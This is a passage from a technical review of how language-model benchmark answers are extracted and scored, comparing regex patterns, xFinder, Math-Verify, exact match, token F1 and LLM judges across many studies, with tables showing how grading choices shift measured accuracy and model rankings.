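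### Is it better to demand a format?

A fixed answer format makes extraction easier but may discourage the model from reasoning. Molfese and colleagues tested this trade-off with eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, limiting each response to 512 tokens. They used four kinds of prompt: one with only the question and its options, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, one prescribing a format such as "Answer: C", and one beginning with five sample questions and answers.

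Four annotators read 1,000 responses to questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of MMLU, and recorded which option each response chose. They agreed almost perfectly on the 200 responses that all four read, with an average kappa of 0.985. The table compares regular expressions and xFinder with the annotators' readings, and gives the model accuracy measured with each method on all 5,700 questions. The xFinder kappas are for the 8B version.

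| Prompt | Kappa, patterns | Kappa, xFinder | No pattern matched | Accuracy, patterns | Accuracy, xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.91 | 0.96 | 5.5% | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.90 | 8.2% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Prescribed format | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.6% | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| Sample questions | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.8% | 60.3% | 60.7% |

With the patterns, the models score about the same whether they reason (57.6%) or answer in the prescribed format (57.7%). With xFinder, they score 2.3 points higher when they reason. The patterns don't show this gain because they miss more answers in the longer responses. The gain measured with xFinder is 3.6 points on science and mathematics questions, but there is no gain on humanities questions.

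The patterns missed 8.2% of the reasoned responses, but xFinder raised the score by only 2.7 points. Many of the missed responses were probably wrong or contained no answer, so the full miss rate would overstate the lost accuracy.

The sample questions produced both the highest overall accuracy and easy extraction, so the trade-off is avoidable. On science and mathematics questions, however, free reasoning scored higher, by 47.2% to 45.4% with xFinder. Reasoning would also help current models much more, since they reason far beyond the 512-token limit.

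Molfese and colleagues also tried taking the option letter with the highest probability immediately after "Answer:". This method's kappa was 0.94 with the prescribed format but only 0.75 when the prompt contained just the question. A model that is free to write may start with something other than a letter and then choose a different option from the one whose letter had the highest probability. The method can't handle step-by-step reasoning, because it takes the answer before the model has reasoned.

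### When the extractor answers the question itself

xFinder's disagreements with the annotators came mostly from responses that the annotators had labelled as having no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues built a test from such cases. It has 1,000 responses whose final answer contradicts their reasoning and 1,000 that argue for several answers. The 8B xFinder recognised 1.9% of the contradictory responses as invalid, and 10.9% of those with several answers. The 0.5B version recognised fewer than 1% of either. This is only partly a failure of extraction. If a benchmark's convention is to grade the last answer stated, then returning that answer is correct even when the reasoning points elsewhere.

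xFinder failed more clearly in another of their tests, which used texts that did not settle on any option. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the 8B version still returned a letter for 68% of the texts written in one style, and 82% of those letters were correct. It could hardly have found the answers in the texts, so it was apparently solving the questions. The 0.5B version returned a letter for up to 97% of the texts, but in that case only 23% were correct, about the rate of guessing.

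An extractor that solves the question itself produces false positives, because it reports its own answer as the tested model's. xFinder can do this because it receives the question and the options. The extraction call in R³-Bench has much less opportunity because it does not receive the problem.

### Why audits still report 98 or 99%

Recent audits found close agreement between extractors and people. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They extracted multiple-choice answers with both a series of patterns and GPT-4o-mini, whose reading took precedence. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini addresses several of the failures described above. It tells the extractor to accept an option's text in place of its letter, ignore letters in explanations of why other options are wrong,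 and return "NONE" if the tested model did not choose an option.

The pipeline extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses. Annotators then reviewed 1,280 items, most of which the pipeline had marked wrong or failed to extract, and agreed with it on 98.7%. This is a demanding check for false negatives, which can occur only among such items. It would mostly miss the opposite error, in which the extractor takes a correct answer from a wrong response.

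*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026), a benchmark of formal logic, reports a smaller audit. GPT-4o extracted the answers, then checked a sample of 100 extractions and flagged five as doubtful. A person reviewed those five and ten others and found one clear error and one ambiguous case, which gives an accuracy of 98 to 99%. In the clear error, the tested model had revised part of its answer midway and the extractor had kept the old version. With one error in 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. No person checked the other 85 extractions, so any mistakes GPT-4o missed there would have gone undetected.

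*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses a Qwen3 model as its extractor. It reports a kappa of 0.94, which measures how well two annotators agreed on whether the extractor was right, not the extractor's accuracy. Because the extractor made some errors, the researchers used a human-labelled sample to correct their scores statistically.

Despite these high figures, extraction can still fail often elsewhere because it depends heavily on the model that wrote the response. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues applied their "Final answer" pattern to every model. On ARC-Easy, which contains simple science questions, the pattern failed on 98.7% of responses from EuroLLM 1.7B and none from EuroLLM 9B. On MMLU-Pro, it failed on 47.4% of responses from the 3B version of Llama 3 but only 1.3% from Gemma 3 27B. Larger models are not always easier to parse. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level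 science questions, the pattern failed on 4.9% of responses from Apertus 8B and 21.2% from Apertus 70B.

Newer models also differ in how often extraction fails. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), copies of one model debate multiple-choice questions, and fixed rules extract their answers. The rules failed on 264 of 3,000 recorded states (8.8%) for DeepSeek-v4-flash and 15 of 3,000 (0.5%) for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

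Training can also change how often a model states an answer. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical notation and to construct counterexamples, then tested it on a third task, choosing the conclusions that follow from a set of premises. Its accuracy fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, and nearly all of the drop came from responses that never chose an answer. The share of responses that settled on any of the listed conclusions fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%.

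## How often does the comparison fail after the answer has been found?

The comparison step also causes many false negatives. On four sets of mathematics problems, three common rule-based checkers rejected 5% to 22% of correct responses. The checkers do worse on science questions, and simple text comparison does worse still when people or models answer in words.

### Exact match and word overlap

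*Exact match* accepts an answer only if it is the same string as a reference answer, usually after some tidying. A common version, from the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, puts both strings in lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and collapses repeated spaces (*On the Tip of the Tongue*, 2026). "The Beatles." then matches "beatles", but "It was the Beatles" does not. The tidying can also create false matches. Deleting punctuation turns 1/2 into 12 and 0.5 into 05, so 1/2 would match 12 but not 0.5.

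Word-overlap scores give partial credit. The usual one is *token F1*, which *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) computes from two shares. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. A threshold then turns the score into a mark of right or wrong.

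*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) shows how this lowers the score of a correct name inside a longer phrase. If the reference is "Sweden", the answer "Sweden" scores 1.00, but "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 because its recall is 1 and its precision is only 1/4. The wrong answer "not Sweden" would score 0.67 because it is shorter, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept it and reject the correct sentence.

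Wordiness can largely determine the scores on a whole benchmark. In the same paper, GPT-4o-mini answered questions about long personal conversations under three prompts. Its average F1 was 18.7% with one prompt and 52.9% with another that asked for terse answers.

### Comparing values instead of text

After parsing both answers, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* first checks whether the tidied strings are the same or differ only in structure, as a + b and b + a do. It then tests whether numbers agree to a set precision, so 0.333333 can match 1/3, and whether subtracting one expression from the other simplifies to zero. Sets, intervals and matrices have their own rules.

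The three methods treat the same pairs very differently:

| Reference answer | Extracted answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Fails | 0 | Passes |
| 10 | 10 cm | Fails | 0.67 | Passes |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Fails | 0 | Fails if it compares 3 with 180 |
| Sweden | The country is Sweden | Fails | 0.40 | Not built for words |

Math-Verify drops units, so "10 cm" becomes 10. This helps when only one of the two answers has a unit. But the program does not convert between units, and dropping them means that 10 cm would match 10 m.

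Symbolic comparison can also accept responses that don't solve the problem. If the task is to factor x² − 2x + 1, a response that merely repeats the expression would pass, because it is symbolically equal to the reference answer, (x − 1)². Math-Verify guards against one version of this. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), it rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 by default, because a model asked to solve an inequality could simply copy it out. However, this also rejects a correct solution that the model wrote as an inequality.

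### How many correct mathematics responses fail?

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers that researchers use to reward models during training. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses from four models. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing its extracted answer with the reference. Two people repeated 1,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, including 200 on science questions, and agreed with it closely (kappa 0.93).

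The table shows each checker's recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the larger of the two reasoning models. Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepted (1 − FN).

| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math (symbolic) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
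| Math-Verify (symbolic) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

About 99% or more of the responses that each checker accepted were correct. The paper's headline recall of 86% matches the average for the string-matching checker alone. The two symbolic checkers missed about half as many correct responses. Each checker also extracts the answer, so some misses may be extraction failures.

On Skywork-OR1, the hardest set for all three checkers, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 62% with the string-matching checker and 70% with Math-Verify.

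Matching some of the rejected answers to the reference takes more than algebra. In one example, the reference is π/4 and the response gives 45°. The two are equal only because the question asks for an angle, which a checker can't determine without the question as input. In another, the reference is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four items from n, and the response gives its formula as a fraction.

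The comparison fails more often on science questions because their answers are more varied. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance, recall was 0.35 for the string-matching checker, 0.47 for Math-Verify and 0.58 for Qwen-Math. Even with Qwen-Math, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 46%.

### Why recall falls as models improve

Math-Verify's recall was lower for the two reasoning models, at 0.92 on average, than for the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models also solving harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to compare. Recall counts only correct responses, and a weak model's correct responses are mostly to easy problems.

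Suppose the answers in a benchmark are whole numbers for 60 problems and long expressions for the other 40. Suppose also that a checker accepts every correct whole number but only 80% of correct expressions.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct whole numbers | 50 | 60 |
| Correct expressions | 5 | 35 |
| True accuracy | 55% | 95% |
| Measured accuracy | 54% | 88% |
| Recall | 98% | 93% |

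The checker applies the same rules to both models, but it lowers the weak model's score by one point and the strong model's by seven, so the measured gap shrinks from 40 points to 34. Different writing habits could have the same effect, and Huang and colleagues' weaker and stronger models were also trained differently.

A checker that rejects one correct response to a question is likely to reject other correct responses to it, so asking each question several times doesn't average these errors away. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures across eight responses to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of this.

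### Rewriting the reference answer

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without human labels. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Each checker then compared the rewrite with the original, so any rejection must be a false negative.

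Xin's main figures cover only the kinds of rewrite that each checker is supposed to handle, so the four checkers were tested on slightly different sets of rewrites. The last column, which covers all the rewrites, is calculated by combining these figures with Xin's separate figures for the rest.

| Checker | Accepted, claimed kinds only | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87% |
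| String, numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify reading plain expressions only | 53.8% | 42% |

The string normaliser ranks first in the main figures partly because its stated scope is narrower. It rejected every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set, but these fell outside that scope and were not counted as errors.

When Math-Verify parsed LaTeX, 93% of its failures came from spaces and punctuation rather than the mathematics. For example, it accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. A few lines of code could fix most of these errors.

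The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Hugging Face recommends reading both LaTeX and plain expressions in model answers, so the plain-only setting is a poor choice for most benchmarks. But if a paper only names Math-Verify as its checker, readers cannot tell which setting produced its scores.

The second checker in the table also produced systematic false positives. It allows a relative error of 0.01%, so when the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. It accepted no off-by-one answers when the reference was smaller.

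These acceptance rates don't translate directly into lost accuracy. Models rarely produce all of these rewrites, and Xin did not estimate how the failures would affect any model's score.

### Checking rejected responses

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked at real responses instead. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Xu and colleagues kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. Two language models then judged these responses, and both considered 87,000 (38.5%) correct. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake.

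The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, not a false negative rate, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. There were about a million responses, so the false negative rate would be roughly 10% if all the others were correct and accepted, and higher if some were not.

All of these responses had a box for the checker to read, so most of the errors probably arose in the comparison. The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the model's answer, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting was the second most common cause and notation the third. Other examples include 18.8° against 18.8, "1, 3" against "1 and 3", and the same pairs of numbers in a different order.

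Xu and colleagues also list 85.71 against 600/7, and 1.3% against 1.27%, as false negatives. Both pairs differ by rounding, and a benchmark that asks for an exact answer could reasonably reject the rounded values.

### Separating extraction from comparison

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the mathematics checker on its Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports an average gain of 4.66 points on 1,324 hard problems. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, and the order of the top 20 changed. The old checker had failed both at extraction, where it could not extract DeepSeek's boxed answers, and at comparison, where it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. The average gain doesn't separate the effects of these two failures.

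*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It takes one set of responses from each of two Qwen3 models and grades it in three ways:

- Scorer A looks for a line that begins "Answer:" and compares the tidied strings.
- Scorer B does the same but falls back on a boxed answer if it finds no such line.
- Scorer C is Math-Verify, with its own extraction and symbolic comparison.

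The prompt specified the "Answer:" line, but Qwen3 had learned in training to box its answers and often gave only the box. Sang, Xu and colleagues had already encountered this mismatch in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, where they measured accuracy on MATH-500 at between 20 and more than 40 points below the figures in Qwen3's technical report.

| Model and benchmark | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C | Gain from box fallback | Gain from Math-Verify |
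|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% | 59.60 | 18.20 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% | 36.68 | 22.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% | 68.33 | 2.50 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% | 74.59 | 3.33 |

Qwen3-8B's measured accuracy on MATH-500 changes by 77.8 points in total, and about three quarters of that comes from extraction. The other 18.2 points come from switching to Math-Verify, which treats 2√2 as equal to √8 and 0.5 as equal to 1/2. That switch also changes the extractor, so the 18.2 points don't measure the effect of comparison alone.

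The AIME results suggest that changing the extractor matters little. Every AIME answer is a whole number, which string comparison can usually handle, and switching to Math-Verify adds only 2.5 to 3.3 points. The much larger gain on MATH-500 therefore probably comes mostly from better comparison.

The split also depends on the order of the changes. If Scorer A had adopted symbolic comparison first, it would have gained little, because it had failed to extract most of the answers. Poor extraction can therefore hide a poor comparison step.

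Training can change how often a scorer misses correct answers, so the measured effect of training can depend on the scorer. After training that shortened its responses, Qwen3-8B more often wrote a plain "Answer:" line without a box. Its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% with Scorer A but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% with Scorer C. Math-Verify could not extract answers such as "Answer: Evelyn", and a second pass that put them in a box recovered 3.23 points, nearly all of Scorer C's loss.

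### Questions with answers in words

Symbolic comparison helps little when the answer is a name or a phrase. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied questions whose answers mostly appear in an accompanying passage. People labelled eight models' answers to 161 questions from four datasets, 1,288 answers in total, with one annotator per answer.

Exact match had an average correlation of only 0.22 with the human labels. Token F1 reached 0.40 with a threshold of 0.5 and only 0.45 with a threshold of 0.3. The best of three LLM judges, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85. It was given the question, the passage, the reference answer and the answer being graded.

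Exact match rejected every answer from Llama 3.1 70B in the labelled sample. The model often added a percent sign or a unit, such as "38 years" where the reference was 38. Differences in how models write their answers can reverse a ranking. On the dataset Quoref, Mixtral 8x7B scored 13.9% by exact match and Qwen 2 7B scored 33.7%. With the Qwen judge, Mixtral scored 81.2% and Qwen 2 7B scored 61.1%.

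The judge's agreement with people varied with the type of answer:

| Answer type | Questions | Correlation of judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 1.00 |
| Number | 42 | 0.90 |
| Name | 58 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 20 | 0.86 |
| Place | 30 | 0.77 |
| Job | 9 | 0.35 |

The figures for dates and jobs rest on very few questions, but the disagreements about jobs clearly arise because many people have several occupations, and an answer can list too many or too few. For example, the reference answer to a question about which profession two people shared was "actor", and a model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The judge accepted this, while the human annotator marked it wrong. Exact match would also have rejected it, but it would have rejected "He was an actor" as well.

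## How much do scores change when an LLM judge reads the whole response?

An LLM judge that receives the whole response needs neither an extraction pattern nor a comparison rule. Researchers can therefore estimate how much these rules lower measured accuracy by grading the same outputs with the rules and with a judge. Accuracy is usually higher with the judge, but the gap ranges from zero to more than 70 points, depending on the model, the task, the prompt and the rules.

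### Thirty-six models and fifteen tasks

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues made this comparison for 36 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. They used fifteen tasks: six multiple-choice tests, four sets of questions about a passage (which they call context extraction) and five sets of mathematics problems. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues graded every response twice, once with the rule-based checker from the first section and once with an LLM judge, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. The checker searches for "Final answer:" and then applies exact match, ROUGE-L or Math-Verify. They gave the judge the question, the whole response and the reference answer, and treated its marks as the true labels. On average, the checker's marks matched the judge's on 88.8% of multiple-choice responses, 87.3% of mathematics responses and 73.0% of context-extraction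 responses.

They also divided each model's loss into two parts. The parsing loss comes from unparseable responses that the judge marked correct. The matching loss comes from responses in which the pattern found text, but the rule and the judge gave different marks. Suppose the judge passes 80 of 100 responses. The pattern finds nothing in 10 of those 80, and the comparison rule rejects another 15, but it also accepts one response that the judge failed. The rule-based score is 56%, a loss of 24 points, of which 10 come from parsing and 14 from matching.

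Three of the largest losses show how different the causes can be:

| Model and task group | Change in accuracy | From parsing | From matching | Average change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | 17.6 places down |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | 13.3 places down |
| Gemma-3 4B, context extraction | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 1.5 places down |

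**Qwen-3 32B** almost always wrote "Final answer:", but often did not follow it with a bare letter. The pattern captures everything up to the end of the line, so a letter that is in bold or followed by the option's text fails exact match. This explanation of Qwen's failures is an inference, because the paper's worked examples come from other models. Qwen scored lower under the rules than under the judge, by 5.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 27.9 on MMLU and 38.6 on GPQA. On MMLU, the rules and the judge disagreed on 28.3% of Qwen's responses, and nearly all of these were responses that the rules rejected and the judge passed.

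Model size does not explain the loss in measured accuracy. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 points, while the 0.6B version lost 20.8 and the 14B version lost 19.3. Gemma-3 4B's measured accuracy hardly changed on the same tests, but it rose six places in the ranking because other models' scores fell.

The pattern found no answer in 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's responses to MATH, and the rules reported an accuracy 73.1 points below the judge's. The model also scored zero on the 2024 and 2025 sets from AIME, a mathematics competition, because every response was unparseable. Each set has 30 questions, and the judge marked ten of the 2024 answers and three of the 2025 answers correct. The model therefore lost 33.3 points on the 2024 set and 10.0 on the 2025 set. The losses differ because an unparseable response lowers the score only if it contains a correct answer.

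Gemma-3 4B followed the format in its context-extraction responses, but its answers were too wordy to score well on ROUGE-L. The prompt asked for the exact words from the passage, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many of the losses under matching to models writing more than that. The loss ranged from 23.8 points on HotpotQA to 43.0 on CoQA, a set of questions from conversations about a passage.

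Gemma's rank barely changed because most other models lost a similar amount. Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points on context extraction and still rose 6.5 places. The ranking can therefore stay fairly stable even when the average loss is large, and can change a lot when only some models lose points.

### What counts as a matching failure

Whether a failure counts as parsing or matching depends on how the researchers wrote the extraction pattern. In one example from the paper, Falcon-3 7B correctly finds that the square of a length is 45 and ends with "Final answer:" followed by 45 in a LaTeX box. The pattern returns the number with the box and its surrounding marks, so the comparison fails. The study counts this as a matching failure, but an extractor that removed the box would also have fixed it.

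Math-Verify can read boxed answers when configured to, which suggests that this failure came from the configuration. The size of the matching losses on MATH also suggests a configuration problem. For Gemma-3 27B the loss was 27.0 points, so the rules must have rejected at least 27% of the responses that the judge considered correct. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted about 95% of correct responses to one set of mathematics problems. The models and problems differed, but part of the gap between the rules and the judge is probably due to weak rules rather than a limit on what rules can do.

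In another example, the question was "What is the ISA?" and the reference answer was "Identity Structure Analysis (ISA)". Llama-3 1B gave that name within a 45-word sentence about what the method does, but left out the agreed phrase "Final answer:", so the study counts the response as a parsing failure. If the model had put the phrase before its sentence, the word-overlap rule would probably have rejected the answer instead.

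### Can the judge's marks serve as the truth?

The study's "true" labels come from a judge that reads the whole response, so an error by that judge counts against the rules. If the judge passes a wrong response and the rules correctly reject it, the study records a loss of accuracy. The comparison therefore depends on the human check.

Eleven people labelled a random sample of responses, 3,212 in total, and agreed with the judge on 97.5%. Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 96.3%, and highest on AIME 2025, at 99.4%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sorted the 80 disagreements by cause:

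| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous answer that could reasonably pass or fail | 33% |
| Long answer with several intermediate results or partial answers | 22% |
| Reading error by the person | 19% |
| Reading error by the judge | 17% |
| Subtle difference in meaning from the reference | 9% |

Long answers confused the judge in only about 18 of the 3,212 responses, although this is the error one would expect from showing a judge the whole response. Even if every disagreement had inflated the judge's scores, average accuracy would have been about 2.5 points too high, far less than the three losses above.

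The check is less informative about individual models, because the sample contains only about six labels for each of the study's 540 combinations of model and task. Errors concentrated in one model's responses could easily go unnoticed. There is some reason for concern on CoQA, where a small encoder that the researchers trained on the judge's labels as a cheaper grader disagreed with the judge on about a quarter of Gemma-3 4B's responses. The 43-point loss there is therefore less certain than the average for the whole task group.

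The same caution applies to the agreement figures. On context extraction, people agreed with the judge on about 96.8% of responses and the rules agreed with it on 73.0%. If the judge's errors are unrelated to whether the rules agree with it, the rules' agreement with people is:

0.968 × 73.0% + 0.032 × 27.0% = 71.5%

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use this correction and consider its assumption consistent with their data. But the judge may err mostly on long answers, which the rules tend to reject. At the extreme, the rules would be right every time the judge was wrong, and the rules' agreement with people would rise to 76.2%, which is still low.

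The rules sometimes gave a higher score than the judge. Apertus 8B, for example, scored 5.8 points higher on GPQA with the rules. The paper's figures for net change and agreement imply that about 7% of its responses passed under the rules but failed under the judge, and the opposite happened for about 1%. In those 7%, the pattern had found the correct letter after "Final answer:". The judge's instructions were to disregard the reasoning, so it should normally have passed these responses. It may have marked lucky guesses wrong because of their poor reasoning, since several other weak models show the same effect on these difficult questions.

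### Rules, judges and people on the same responses

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, includes a smaller comparison of both graders against human marks. It covers three models and 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, and one person marked each of the 1,200 responses. The prompt asked for "the answer is X", and the developers extracted answers with patterns from the Apertus project. For the other grader, three LLM judges read the question, the whole response and the reference answer, and the developers averaged their marks.

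| Benchmark | Model | Rules | Judges | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 84% | 88.7% | 89% |
| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 79% | 84.0% | 85% |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80% | 80.0% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 66.3% | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3-32B | 59% | 73.7% | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-27B | 59% | 61.0% | 59% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 92.3% | 92% |
| GSM8K | Qwen-3-32B | 59% | 90.0% | 90% |
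| GSM8K | Gemma-3-27B | 82% | 93.0% | 93% |
| GPQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 49.3% | 50% |
| GPQA | Qwen-3-32B | 54% | 64.0% | 62% |
| GPQA | Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 46.3% | 46% |

The judges' scores were always within two points of the human score, while the rules' scores were up to 35 points too low. For Llama on GSM8K, individual marks correlated with the human marks at 0.34 for the rules and 0.99 for the judges.

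On 100 MMLU questions, Gemma scored one point higher than Qwen with the rules, but Qwen scored four points higher with the judges and five points higher with human marking. A lead of five responses is weak evidence about the two models in general, but it is good evidence about the grading, because all three methods marked the same responses. Qwen also leads in the report's judge-graded results on the whole of MMLU, by 84.0% to 80.4%.

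The rules also distorted other comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, they tied Gemma with Qwen for first place, while the person's marks put Gemma last. On GSM8K, they widened a one-point gap between Gemma and Llama to 25 points. The developers explain that Gemma followed the requested format more closely, while other models used bold, italic or boxed text that the patterns did not cover.

Two of the models also appear in the 36-model study, where the losses look quite different. This table compares the change in accuracy caused by the rules, measured against the judge in the 36-model study and against the person in the EuroLLM study:

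| Benchmark | Qwen-3 32B, 36-model study | Qwen-3 32B, EuroLLM study | Gemma-3 27B, 36-model study | Gemma-3 27B, EuroLLM study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −27.9 | −6 | +0.3 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | −37.7 | −14 | −0.9 | 0 |
| GPQA | −38.6 | −8 | +0.2 | 0 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −31 | −0.8 | −11 |

Qwen lost most on multiple choice in one study and most on word problems in the other. The difference between human and judge marking is far too small to explain this. The prompts, patterns and sampling settings all differed, so nobody can use a model's loss in one study to correct a score from another.

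The two studies are not fully independent, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and Boizard worked on both and each study used a Nemotron model as a judge. The EuroLLM comparison still strengthens the case against the rules, since its true labels do not come from a judge.

### When the judge also rejects answers

These two studies used large judges that agreed closely with people. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, used a much smaller judge, the 3.8-billion-parameter phi4-mini. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulations. The scoring rules first tried exact match, then approximate word overlap, then a comparison of the numbers in the two answers. For 62 yes-or-no questions, the rules compared the first word, and the judge did not grade these questions.

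Pall reports scores for the rules alone, the judge alone, and a combination that passes a response if either one does. The first two scores have ranks in brackets.

| Model | Rules | Judge | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (9th) | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3rd) | 88.7% (10th) | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (joint 7th) | 98.0% |

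Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the rules' scores and the judge's scores was −0.27. Twelve models are too few to conclude that the two rankings are opposed, but this result is not evidence that they agree.

Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same score from both graders, although they disagreed on 56 responses. The judge passed 28 that the rules had failed and failed 28 that the rules had passed. For Llama-3.3-70B, the judge changed 58 fails to passes and 38 passes to fails. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the total, so they can't be seen in a comparison that reports only total accuracy.

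The combined score can't be lower than the rule-based score, because the judge can overturn the rules' failures but not their passes. DeepSeek rose from last place to a tie for first because the judge passed 93 of the 99 responses that the rules had failed. Some of those passes were probably mistakes. Pall reviewed responses on which phi4-mini and another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed, including 14 from DeepSeek. Phi4-mini had passed ten of those 14, and Pall considered seven of the ten wrong. The error rate among all 93 was presumably lower, since the reviewed responses were disputed cases, but DeepSeek's tie for first is still not good evidence of its ability.

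The rules were not a reliable standard either. When a second person answered 44 of the numerical questions to test the benchmark, the rules rejected eight of the answers (18%). Pall checked all eight and found that they matched the reference answers in substance and differed only in presentation, such as units, currency symbols and how much working they showed.

Pall found that length did not predict which rejected responses the judge would pass, after accounting for question type and model. Different output limits also affected the results. With a common limit of 512 tokens, DeepSeek's score under the rules rose by 10.6 points, while the scores of ten other models changed by at most 4.2.

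The choice of judge can also change scores substantially. Ho and colleagues had three judges mark the same answers to questions about passages. Mistral 7B scored 1.2% on the Quoref dataset under exact match, but 57.9%, 65.6% and 80.5% under the three judges. All three judges' scores show that exact match was far too strict, but they differ by up to 22.6 points. The lowest of the three came from Qwen 2.5 72B, the judge that agreed most closely with people.

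### Wrong format or no answer?

A judge that reads the whole response normally returns only a mark, which doesn't show whether a failed response contained a wrong answer or none. MedVision, a benchmark in which models measure and locate structures in medical images, uses a language model, Gemma-4-31B, to separate formatting failures from missing answers. According to MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the published scores count an answer only if it appears between a pair of tags. Gemma then searches the full text of every response for an answer.

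This model only extracts answers, although the documentation calls it a judge. It receives neither the image nor the reference answer, and it does not decide whether a value is correct. It must quote the passage that contains the answer. A program then finds the quotation in the original response and takes the numbers from there, so the extractor cannot add a number that is not in the response.

Each response gets one of four outcomes: an answer in the expected format, an answer in another format, no stated answer, or undetermined. A response is undetermined if the pattern failed and the second reader's output was unusable, which happened for about 0.4% of all responses. MedVision publishes one report with the original extraction and another with the recovered answers, and uses the same code to calculate the scores in both.

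| Task | Responses | Rejected by the pattern | Recovered by the second reader | Still without a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a tumour or lesion | 43,938 | 23.0% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| Angle or distance | 37,080 | 26.2% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | 5.0% | 1.6% |

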